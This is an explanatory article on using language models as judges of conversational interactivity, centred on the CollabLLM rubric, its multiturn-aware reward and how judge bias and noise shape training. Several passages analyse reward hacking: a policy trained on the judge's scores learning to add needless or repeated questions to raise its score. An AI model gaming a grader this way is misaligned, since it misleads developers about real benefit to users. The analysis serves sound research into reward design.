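# Language models as judges of conversational interactivity, and how far their scores can be trusted as a training reward

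## How language models are used to grade conversations

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time, and a chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer users. Since the early 2020s, developers have also used these models to grade conversations. They give the model a conversation and a written description of what a good one looks like, and it returns a score. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

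Developers use the scores to rank finished assistants and as rewards in training, which are numbers that guide changes to another model. Scores need to be more accurate for training, because their errors can affect the trained model's behaviour. One quality developers now grade this way is interactivity, roughly how well an assistant engages a user and asks about what it needs to know. In the best-known case, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants partly on a judge's interactivity score.

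### Why no rule can do the grading

A program can check some answers by comparing a maths result with the known solution or running tests on code. Conversational replies can rarely be checked this way. If a user asks for help with a letter to a landlord about broken heating, thousands of different letters would do, and a good first reply might only ask how long the heating has been off. A rule that counted question marks would reward pointless questions, while one that looked for key phrases would miss a good letter that used other words.

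Older automatic metrics measure how many words a reply shares with a reference text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as ineffective for open-ended questions. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) still counts creative writing and brainstorming among the tasks that have no ground truth to check replies against.

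Human ratings remain the usual standard for grading open conversation, but training needs more of them than people can practically provide. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 replies to each prompt in sets of about 20,000 prompts, so one pass through a set requires about 320,000 grades.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

Many judges are ordinary chat models with no special training in grading. The whole set-up then sits in the prompt, the text that the developer feeds to the model. A judge prompt usually contains most of these parts:

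- an opening instruction that sets the role, such as "act as an impartial judge";
- the earlier conversation, as context;
- the text to grade, between markers that show where it starts and stops;
- sometimes a reference answer;
- the rubric, meaning the written criteria and the scale;
- an output format for the score.

Rubrics vary widely in how specific they are. The default single-answer prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists six factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and a scale from 1 to 10, without defining the individual scores. The conversation prompt in *CollabLLM* has only three levels for interactivity, each with a description and an example. Gunjal and colleagues went further and had a model write a separate checklist of 7 to 20 items for every prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language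 Models*, note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and treat scales with a description for each level as a middle ground.

The judge normally writes a few sentences of reasoning and then gives the score in a fixed format, such as a number inside double square brackets. A short program extracts the number. If the judge breaks the format, the program finds no score. In one early test by Zheng and colleagues, this happened in up to 3.8% of verdicts from Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and in none from GPT-4.

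The reasoning comes first because a language model produces text from left to right, so its score depends on the explanation it has already written. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 a pair of answers to each question in both orders. With the default prompt, which already asked for a short explanation, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut that to 6. Some of the remaining failures occurred because GPT-4 repeated the mistake from the answer it was grading in its own solution.

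### Choices that change the score

A judge can grade one reply on a scale, or it can compare two replies and name the better one or a tie. Comparison makes small differences easier to catch, but the number of pairs grows quickly (16 replies form 120 pairs), and the verdict can depend on which reply comes first. Single grading needs one call per reply and yields a number that training can use directly. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences and that absolute scores can shift when the judge model changes. They also converted GPT-4's single grades into comparisons and checked them against its pairwise verdicts. The two agreed 97% of the time when ties were excluded and 70% when they were included. Ties are a problem for training because two replies with equal scores provide no information about which one to encourage.

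Giving the judge a reference answer to check against reduced the failures in the maths test above further, to 3 of 20. The benefit can carry over into training. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical prompts and tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model whose reward came from a 1–10 rating alone scored 23.9%, and one whose judge also had a reference answer scored 31.7%. A reference answer is little help in judging interactivity, though, because it shows where a conversation should end up, while the best next reply may be a question that depends on what the user has left out. The prompt in *CollabLLM* supplies a correct answer, but only for a separate accuracy grade.

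The last choice is how much of the conversation to grade. A grader who sees only one reply cannot see what a question in it leads to. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an essay on the Evaluating Evals blog, argues that human raters who grade this way reward immediate answers over clarifying questions, and that assistants learn to be overeager as a result. Grading the whole conversation avoids this problem, but it produces a single score that doesn't show which replies earned it. The layout of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 sometimes attributed the wrong text to the assistant's earlier reply. Putting the full conversation into one prompt greatly reduced these errors.

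### From human ratings to rubric rewards

Language model judges were introduced into training to replace human judges. The training procedure comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and having the results scored. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns probabilities to possible replies given the conversation so far. In a typical training step, the policy generates a batch of replies, each reply receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make high-scoring replies more probable. A training run repeats this step many times.

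Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the reward could come from human choices between pairs. Their subjects were Atari games and simulated robots, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

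1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer.
3. The researchers trained the policy to score well with the reward model.

Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

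The third step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In language-model training, PPO makes a reply more likely when its reward exceeds the prediction of a separate value model, and it limits how much the policy gains from a large change in one update. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain that this penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. Their method, DPO, doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of replies in which one is labeled as better, raising the probability of that reply and lowering that of the other.

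AI feedback came into use at the end of 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's. It kept human labels for helpfulness. The researchers showed the model a conversation, two possible replies marked A and B, and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. In the basic version, the model wrote no reasoning, and the researchers took the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its judgment. When the model reasoned first, the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and training went better after the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. They trained a preference model on about 183,000 of the AI comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained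 on human labels for harm.

Zheng and colleagues tested how well a model's verdicts match people's on general conversation, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures did much to win acceptance for model judges, but they are dated, since the judge was a 2023 model, and they needed careful reading even then. With ties counted, agreement on the first turn was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where chance would give 33%. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. A training reward mostly has to separate replies from the same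 policy, which looks much more like the closely matched case.

In Constitutional AI, the judge labelled data beforehand and a reward model scored replies during training. Since 2025, many developers have placed the judge directly in the training loop with a rubric in its prompt, which is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. In the version by Gunjal and colleagues, the judge marks each checklist item as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. An essential item weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a checklist has one of each, a reply that misses only the optional item earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. Checking a maths answer is the special case in which the checklist has one item.

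A variant in which the judge received the whole checklist and returned one overall rating from 1 to 10 did even better in their tests. On HealthBench, it beat training on a rating without a checklist by up to 31% (relative). GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and that evaluation, so part of the gain may come from a better fit to this one judge. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, was smaller, at up to 7%, but can't be explained this way.

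Their training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and makes the replies above average more likely and those below it less likely. If the scores are 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6, so the first reply becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the reward doesn't push the middle two either way. Eight of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate use GRPO, more than any other algorithm, while others use PPO or DPO. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now one component of a longer process that also includes imitating written examples and training on checkable answers.

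### True quality, bias and noise

All of these methods treat the judge's number as if it were the quality that developers care about. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write down what the number contains instead:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score can be modeled as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. True quality is what the score is meant to measure, such as real benefit to the user. Bias is error that varies with a feature of the text, such as its length, and noise is random error. The sum is a simplification, since biases overlap and are hard to tell apart, and nobody can observe true quality directly.

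In an invented example, the user with the broken heating asks for a letter. The assistant asks how long the heating has been off, and the user says nine days. The assistant writes a decent letter, then ends by asking the same question again. A judge grades this conversation for interactivity three times, using the same prompt. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the judge's written reasoning differs between runs, and its score can differ too. Suppose the conversation deserves a 6, and this judge gives credit for any question, needed or not.

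| Grading | Score | True quality | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 | +2 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 6 | +2 | +1 |
| Third | 7 | 6 | +2 | −1 |

The average is 8. Averaging removed all the noise in this example, but in practice it only reduces it. If the errors are independent, averaging four gradings halves the noise's typical size. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, so even a thousand gradings would still average 8. A developer who sees only the scores can tell how much they vary, but not that they are 2 points too high. Finding that out takes evidence from outside the judge, such as ratings by people who notice the repeated question.

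Bias does no harm in training if it is the same for every reply. GRPO subtracts the group average, so 2 points added to every score cancel out, and in DPO the order within each pair does not change. Bias is a problem when it favours some replies over others. Suppose the policy also produced a version of the conversation without the repeated question, which deserves a 7 and gets a 7. It scores lower than the version with the repeated question, which deserves a 6 but averages 8, so the training step makes the repeated question more likely.

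## What an interactivity score measures

Interactivity is how well an assistant in a conversation finds out what the user needs and responds to it. An interactivity score is a judge's rating of that quality. The score's meaning depends on the rubric's wording, which varies widely between projects.

### The CollabLLM rubric

In the prompt that Wu and colleagues wrote for *CollabLLM*, interactivity covers the assistant's "engagement, clarity, and ability to understand the user's needs". The judge chooses between three levels:

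| Score | Engagement | Questions | User's needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Very engaging | Asks all relevant questions | Clearly addresses them and greatly helps with the problem | Checks that the user means the causes of climate change, then asks whether they want examples or an overview |
| 2 | Somewhat engaging | Asks some relevant questions | Moderately addresses them, with noticeable gaps | Asks whether the user means the effects of climate change, then probes no further |
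| 1 | Limited | Asks few relevant questions | Minimally addresses them, with significant gaps | Replies that climate change is bad and asks nothing |

The rubric combines several qualities into one score as if they rose and fell together, though often they don't. An assistant can ask every relevant question and then write a poor letter, or write an excellent letter without asking anything. The rubric has no weights and no rule for such mixed cases, so the judge has to decide which qualities matter most, and two conversations that both score 2 may have little in common.

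The examples push that decision towards questions. All three are about climate change, and they differ mainly in how much the assistant asks. The reply in the lowest-scoring example is vague and also contains no question. No example shows a good reply without a question or a bad reply with one, so a judge that relies on the examples could grade mostly on how much the assistant asks.

When the judge grades interactivity, it has the target question (the task the user wants done) and the correct answer that Wu and colleagues supply for grading accuracy. The assistant has neither, and must work out the task from messages that are often vague. The extra information can help the judge recognise when the assistant asks a relevant question, because it shows what the user left out. But a question can also look pointless to a judge that already has the answer, and a reasonable guess can look careless.

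The judge grades accuracy in the same call, as 0 or 1, based only on the assistant's last answer. Wu and colleagues instruct it to treat the two grades as independent, so an assistant that asks good questions and then gets the answer wrong should still be able to score 3 for interactivity. But the top level also requires that the assistant "significantly enhances understanding and problem-solving", which a wrong answer hardly does, and the prompt doesn't specify which instruction takes priority. The output format helps a little because the judge writes its interactivity grade before anything about accuracy, though its input includes the correct answer from the start.

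Wu and colleagues rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1, which affects how large an improvement looks. On document writing, the best baseline scored 0.62 and the best trained model 0.92, a relative gain of 48%. If the rescaling turns a 1 into 0 and a 3 into 1, the original averages were 2.24 and 2.84, a relative gain of 27%. Both percentages are correct, because a relative gain depends on where the scale puts zero. On the same assumption, and if the judge gave only whole grades, at least 84% of the trained model's conversations already had the top grade. That would leave little room on the scale to measure further improvement or to separate good conversations from excellent ones.

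The rubric also doesn't lower the grade for a needless question, a repeated question or a conversation that drags on. Wu and colleagues did care about these faults, since they instructed the assistant to keep exchanges concise and limit repetition. They measure length separately by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, but a token count can't distinguish a needed question from a needless one of the same length.

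### Four test conversations

The user with the broken heating can show where the wording runs out. In these invented cases, a judge grades each short exchange by itself:

1. The user asks for a letter to the landlord and gives no details. The assistant asks how long the heating has been off and whether the landlord already knows.
2. The user gives the dates, the landlord's name and the repair deadline, and asks for a short letter. Before writing anything, the assistant asks whether the heating is gas or electric, which would not change the letter.
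3. The user pastes in the finished letter and asks for the spelling to be corrected. The assistant returns the letter with every error fixed and adds nothing.
4. The user asks for a letter. The assistant replies that a cold flat sounds miserable and that the user is right to stand up for themselves, but neither writes a letter nor asks a question.

The needed question in the first case should score well, possibly a 3. A strict judge could still give it a 2, because the assistant didn't ask about a deadline and the user has no letter yet. In *CollabLLM* the judge normally grades several turns, so it would often see the letter that followed. The grade is then fairer, but it also depends on how the simulated user happened to answer.

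The score for the gas-or-electric question depends on how the judge interprets "relevant". A judge could award a 2 because the question is about the heating and so relevant to the topic, or a 1 if it noticed that the question is not relevant to the task. The description of the top example mentions "necessary clarifications", but the levels themselves refer only to relevant ones.

The spelling correction is the hardest to grade, because all three grades are defensible. The request was clear, so there was nothing to ask. An assistant that asks nothing has therefore asked "all relevant questions", as level 3 requires, but it has also asked few relevant questions, which is the wording of level 1. It has fully met the user's needs, which supports a 3, but a judge guided by the examples would look for a question and not find one.

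The sympathetic reply could score 1 because it does nothing about the letter. It could also score 2 because the rubric lists engagement first without specifying whether that means warmth or work on the task.

If a judge reads "few relevant questions" literally, it will mark down the spelling correction, and a policy trained on the judge's scores can avoid the penalty by adding a question to every correct answer.

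### Related qualities

Interactivity overlaps with several other qualities that developers measure, and the names are easy to mix up.

Helpfulness is the quality closest to interactivity. Wu and colleagues wrote a separate helpfulness rubric, which they used as an alternative reward in a comparison. It describes six scores, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2, based on whether the reply fits the user's intent, gives useful information and is clear. Unlike the interactivity judge, the helpfulness judge counts inaccuracies against the reply and grades that reply alone. It can therefore undervalue clarifying questions, as human raters can when they see one reply at a time.

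Wu and colleagues show this with a coding task. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. One reply gave code immediately, with unrequested steps such as deleting common words. Another first asked about the user's preferences. The helpfulness judge scored the first reply higher, although its code was wrong. Rewards that took the next few turns into account were higher for the second reply, and that conversation ended with code that passed every test. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it shows that the two scores can disagree but not how often.

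User satisfaction is what users themselves report. In their study with people, Wu and colleagues had participants rate the assistant from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges. Unlike the judge's scale, the participants' scale included a reason to mark down needless questions. An assistant that "required repeated clarifications" falls in the poor band, at 3 to 4. At 7 to 8, questions count in the assistant's favour if they move the document forward. Even a perfect interactivity judge might disagree with these ratings, because a user can enjoy a conversation in which the assistant never found out what they needed.

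"Engagement" also commonly means the time people spend with a product, which is different from interactivity and can move in the opposite direction. A long session may mean that the user is absorbed or that the assistant keeps getting things wrong. Wu and colleagues treat less time spent as an improvement.

A conversation is more efficient when the user needs less reading, writing and waiting to get a given result. A good question can raise both efficiency and interactivity if it prevents a bad draft. But each further question requires another reply from the user, and eventually that effort outweighs the benefit. The interactivity rubric has no way to record when this happens.

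Finally, interactivity is broader than the quality of a single clarifying question. A clear, specific and polite question can still be a poor choice if the assistant has already asked four in a row. An assistant can also be highly interactive without asking anything, for example by noticing that the user misunderstood a word and explaining it.

### Two other rubrics

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) grade only the clarifying question. They trained a small model to book restaurants, trains and hotels, and rewarded it for asking users about ambiguous requests. The judge checks whether the question is relevant, precise, clear, specific, connected to the conversation so far, and constructive. It outputs 1 for a high-quality question and 0 for a low-quality one. A reply with no question also gets 0.

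This grade is much easier to interpret than the *CollabLLM* score, and it suits the training data, which the researchers built from conversations where the assistant can't succeed without asking. In their tests, task success rose from about 26% to 46% while the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so the model did not just learn to ask more. But they tested it on the same kind of booking conversations. In ordinary use many requests are clear, and the grade would give every correct direct answer to them a 0. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no explicit penalty for unnecessary questions and could encourage long or repetitive ones in other settings.

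*CollabBench* (2026), by contrast, defines interactivity more broadly. An AI agent plays two cooperative games with a partner, one about household chores and one about cooking. The judge receives a profile of that partner, such as a player who is anxious and hesitates, and grades the agent on helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy together. Helpfulness is therefore part of interactivity here, whereas Wu and colleagues grade it separately. To reach the top level, the agent must communicate in a way that suits the player emotionally, and a message it chose to send must clearly improve coordination or lighten the player's load.

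The profile makes the grade more sensible in one respect, because a reassuring message that helps an anxious player may only annoy a confident one. Unlike the other two rubrics, this one explicitly counts unnecessary messages as weaknesses. But it ties interactivity to emotional support, so a brisk, well-coordinated partner can't reach the top level. The judge also reads the agent's internal reasoning and unsent messages, which the player never sees, so part of the score reflects things that could not have affected the player's experience. The prompt lists three levels but allows ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0, without specifying which values belong to which level.

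The penalty for unnecessary messages also weakens once the score enters training. The reward for each step adds a full point whenever the agent sends a message, so even a message with the worst grade earns 1.1, more than the 1.0 for a silent action with the best grade. The researchers combined the two signals to discourage empty chatter, but it is a separate reward for finishing the task that discourages it, since each message uses up a turn.

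The table shows grades for the four test conversations under four rubrics. The grades are ones that each rubric's wording seems to allow, and a real judge might give different ones.

| Conversation | *CollabLLM* interactivity (1–3) | *CollabLLM* helpfulness (0–1) | *CollabBench* interactivity | *SpeakRL* question quality (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed question | 2 or 3 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Moderate | 1 |
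| Gas-or-electric question | 1 or 2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | Low or moderate | 0 or 1 |
| Spelling correction | 1, 2 or 3 | 1.0 | Moderate | 0 |
| Sympathetic reply | 1 or 2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | Low or moderate | 0 |

When a user wants a spelling corrected and the assistant corrects it, the response gets full marks for helpfulness and none for question quality. If a developer trains on one of these scores and reports better "collaboration", the behaviour they describe could be quite different depending on which score they used.

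### Common ground as a firmer basis

None of these rubrics includes an explanation of what questions are for. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* criticises *CollabLLM* for not formally defining its measures of user experience, and suggests building on a theory from psychology. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) start from common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and believe they share. Grounding is the process of adding to common ground.

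On their account, a contribution to a conversation has two parts. One person says something, and the other must then give evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says yes. Her question shows that she missed only the end of his, so he can fix the problem with one word.

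People stop checking their understanding when they reach what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that they understand each other well enough "for current purposes". The word "relevant" in the *CollabLLM* rubric sets no such standard. Under the grounding criterion, a clarifying question is needed when the assistant doesn't yet understand the request well enough for the task. How much understanding is enough depends on the task. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the phone number back more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would make it useless. For the same reason, an assistant can reasonably check a bank account number that the user has already typed.

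Under the theory, a direct answer can also be evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan list three common forms of such evidence: an acknowledgment such as "uh huh", a fitting next turn, and continued attention. The corrected letter is a fitting next turn, and it shows that the assistant understood the request at least as clearly as any question could have.

Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort is that people try to minimise the work both sides do together, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. This suggests a rough test for when an assistant should ask a question. Suppose answering takes the user 10 seconds, while reading and correcting a wrong draft takes 60. If only the user's time matters, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above one in six. Clark and Brennan add that this effort depends on the medium. Typing takes more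 effort than speaking, and changing speakers is harder on a keyboard, so people try to do more in each turn. An assistant in a text chat would therefore often do better to ask two needed questions together than one at a time.

Some researchers have turned parts of the theory into things they can count. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each turn in conversation logs with acts such as clarifying, acknowledging, following up and repairing a misunderstanding. According to *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), a clarification seeks a better understanding of what has been said, while a follow-up carries the conversation forward. Even Shaikh and colleagues' human annotators often disagreed at first about which was which, so a judge given only the word "questions" will probably confuse the two.

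Their counts also show why the number of questions is a poor measure. Chat assistants asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, as did people playing the assistant in a set of booking conversations. Yet users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the chat assistants and only 3% with the human ones. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking at the right moment matters more than asking often. User corrections may be more useful to count, since they show that understanding failed. The chat assistants also used too many acknowledgments, which gave a false impression of understanding.

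The main danger in rewarding the visible signs of grounding is that a model can produce them through repetition alone, without any shared plan or goal, as Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) point out in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their benchmark, a person and a model solve a puzzle that requires them to coordinate, so success is evidence of common ground. Success is harder to fake than a friendly "I see", but the method only works for tasks with a clear outcome.

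Another option is to decide in advance which questions are needed. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, does this by recording the gaps in each task's instructions. The agent gets a useful answer only if its question targets one of these gaps. Otherwise, it gets a fixed reply that the question is irrelevant. The developers keep a task only if models pass it less than 5% of the time without asking questions and at least one model passes it 85% of the time when given all the missing details. The score, called ASK-F1, uses the standard F1 measure to combine the share of questions that target a gap with the share of gaps the agent finds. By the usual formula, an agent that found all four gaps in a task by asking ten questions would score 0.57, and one that found them with four questions would score 1.

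Wu and colleagues used a similar idea in one test, a set of questions about short stories, each labeled ambiguous or clear. For example, "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous if two groups of people leave in the story. The trained model asked for clarification more often than the original model on both ambiguous and clear questions, which an interactivity score alone would not show.

Labels like these are practical for prepared tasks but not for open conversation, where nobody has listed the gaps beforehand. Over-asking is also harder to judge when an assistant remembers users between sessions. If the user explained last week that the heating is electric, asking again today is over-asking, but a judge that receives only today's conversation cannot detect this. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether common ground survives when a system compresses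 a conversation into stored memory and retrieves it later.

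## From an interactivity score to a training reward

A judge grades a whole conversation, but training adjusts one reply at a time, so CollabLLM uses a multiturn-aware reward to score individual replies. Wu and colleagues simulate several continuations of the conversation from each reply, score each one, and give the reply the average score. The interactivity score is one of three terms in that calculation, and its size relative to the other two determines how much the judge's errors affect the reward.

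### Scoring one conversation

Wu and colleagues score a conversation with this formula:

conversation reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

Task success compares what the conversation produced with a reference. In maths it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in coding it depends on whether the final code passes a set of tests. For documents it is BLEU, which measures word overlap with a published article. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, although results tables usually multiply it by 100.

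The second term penalizes text that the user has to read or write, where λ (lambda) is the penalty per token and "min" caps the total penalty at 1. The third term is the judge's rating of qualities such as interactivity, on a scale from 0 to 1. A conversation's reward can therefore range from −1 to 2.

### Crediting a single reply

If the formula were applied straight after a clarifying question, task success would be zero, because the assistant has not produced anything yet. Wu and colleagues therefore look ahead:

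1. The policy writes a reply to the conversation so far.
2. A user simulator, GPT-4o-mini, answers in the role of the user, and the policy responds. This continues for at most two further turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. The researchers call this limit the window.
3. They repeat the simulation three times from the same reply.
4. They apply the formula to each of the three conversations and average the results.

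In symbols, the multiturn-aware reward of a reply m is

MR(m) = E[R(h, m, f)] ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + R₃) / 3

Here h is the conversation up to the user's latest message, f is a possible continuation, R is the conversation reward, and E is the average over all continuations, weighted by how likely they are. Three samples give only a rough estimate of that average. Even so, scoring one reply takes up to six simulated user messages, six further replies and three judgments.

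In an invented example, the user with the broken heating asks for a letter to the landlord. Reply A is a question about how long the heating has been off, and reply B is a full draft with guessed dates. The table uses the penalty that Wu and colleagues set for documents, 0.0001 per token, and an assumed conversion of the judge's grades of 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Continuation | BLEU | Tokens | Token charge | Judge's score | Conversation reward |
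|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| A, second | 0.36 | 1,200 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| A, third | 0.38 | 800 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| B, first | 0.34 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B, second | 0.38 | 1,400 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| B, third | 0.36 | 1,600 | 0.16 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The question earns a reward of 1.11 and the draft earns 0.54, so training would favour the question. Of the 0.57 difference, 0.50 comes from the judge's score, 0.05 from shorter conversations and 0.02 from better letters.

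Wu and colleagues describe the multiturn-aware reward as an estimate of a reply's causal effect. Earlier methods scored finished conversations and credited every reply in them, including those that contributed nothing. Starting several continuations from the same point shows what the reply itself changed. But the effect is on a simulated user, whose instructions favour replies that ask questions. The simulator is told to make vague or incomplete requests early on and to supply the necessary information whenever the assistant asks. Real users sometimes give all the details at once, ignore a question or leave.

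The window also limits the penalty for added text. If a question prolongs the conversation by five turns, the reward covers only the first two, so the policy incurs no penalty for the text in the other three.

An alternative to simulation for dividing credit between replies is to train a second model to predict the final result of a conversation, then use it to estimate how much each turn contributed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, using CollabLLM's document and maths set-ups. In one version, the turns' rewards add up exactly to the reward for the final result, so dividing the credit can't inflate the total. They report that their method consistently beat a baseline in which a judge decided how much credit each turn deserved. They also argue that judges are often biased and are too slow for this kind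 of training.

### From rewards to a trained model

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. CollabLLM lists the trained versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct", so Wu and colleagues probably started with the version Meta had already trained to chat.

The first training data came from a different model, GPT-4o, which played the assistant and wrote several replies to each user message. The researchers ranked the replies by multiturn-aware reward, added the best one and the simulated user's next message to the conversation, and repeated the process until the conversation ended. This produced 500 conversations per task, each about five turns long.

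They then trained four versions of the model:

- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) learned to imitate the top-ranked replies.
- Offline DPO learned from pairs of higher-ranked and lower-ranked replies.
- PPO started from the SFT model and continued with rewards for its own replies.
- Online DPO started from the Offline DPO model and continued with pairs of its own replies.

Because GPT-4o wrote the first training data, some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model. A version trained on randomly chosen GPT-4o replies would have helped separate that effect from the reward's, but Wu and colleagues don't report one.

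PPO uses the size of the reward, whereas standard DPO uses only which of the two replies scored higher. DPO therefore treats a 0.01 difference in score the same as a 0.50 difference, even though a small error in the judge's score can reverse the order of a close pair.

### What one rubric level is worth

The formula adds task success and the judge's score with equal weight, but each term's influence on the total depends on how much it varies in practice.

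Wu and colleagues don't specify how they rescaled the judge's grades. The example assumes a linear mapping, in which each step up the rubric adds 0.5 to the score. Their results fit this mapping better than they fit dividing the grade by 3. Dividing by 3 would give every conversation at least 0.33, but the untrained model averaged 0.22 on coding.

We can then compare the token penalties with a rubric level. The third row comes from verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library that includes its own version of CollabLLM. verl's *Recipe* (2025) gives example settings for maths.

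| Setting | Price per token | Cost of 1,000 tokens | Tokens that cancel out one rubric level | Charge stops growing at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, maths and coding | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 tokens |
| Wu and colleagues, documents | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 10,000 tokens |
| verl, maths example | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5,000 | No cap listed |

The size of the token penalty determines whether asking needless questions increases the average reward. Suppose a needless question and the user's answer add 50 tokens. The higher penalty reduces the reward by 0.025, so the question increases the average reward if it raises the judge's grade by one level in more than 5% of conversations. With the lower penalty, the threshold is 1%. A judge that even occasionally gives credit for any question would therefore encourage needless ones, unless they also reduced task success.

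The cap weakens the penalty further in maths. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, but the average maths conversation in the tests ran to between 2,370 and 3,400 tokens, depending on the model. Early in a conversation the total is lower, so the penalty can still discourage long replies.

In maths, a correct answer is worth two rubric levels, so a wrong answer in a conversation with the top grade gets the same reward as a correct answer in an equally long conversation with the lowest grade. If the policy always fails a problem, every reply gets zero for task success, and only the judge's score and the token penalty can distinguish the replies. This probably happened often, since even the best trained model solved only 16.5% of the maths problems.

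The effect can be stronger in the verl recipe, which trains with GRPO. As *DeepSeekMath* defined it, GRPO takes each reply's difference from the group's average reward and divides it by the group's standard deviation. If only the judge's scores differ within a group, and only slightly, dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges those differences to the size of an ordinary training signal, even when they are mostly noise.

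For documents, task success affects the reward much less than the judge's score does. Average BLEU ranged from 0.322 to 0.385 across all the models that Wu and colleagues tested. That difference of 0.063 changes the reward by only as much as about an eighth of a rubric level.

The document training data also leaves little room for error in the grades. Preferred replies had an average multiturn-aware reward of 0.312 and rejected ones 0.246, a gap of 0.066. If the judge changes its grade by one level in one of the three simulated conversations, the reward moves by 0.167, more than twice the average gap. In coding and maths the average gaps were 0.287 and 0.316, so one such change usually wouldn't be enough to reverse which reply is preferred.

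### Which model judged during training

Wu and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge that measured interactivity in the final tests, but they don't name the judge that supplied the reward. In Microsoft Research's account of the project, they add only that "a judge model" rated each simulated conversation from 0 to 1.

It is also unclear which rubric the reward used. The paper prints only one interactivity prompt, the three-level one, and labels it as a metric. Wu and colleagues probably used it for the reward too, since they describe both scores as measuring interactivity and print a separate prompt for the helpfulness reward, but they don't confirm this.

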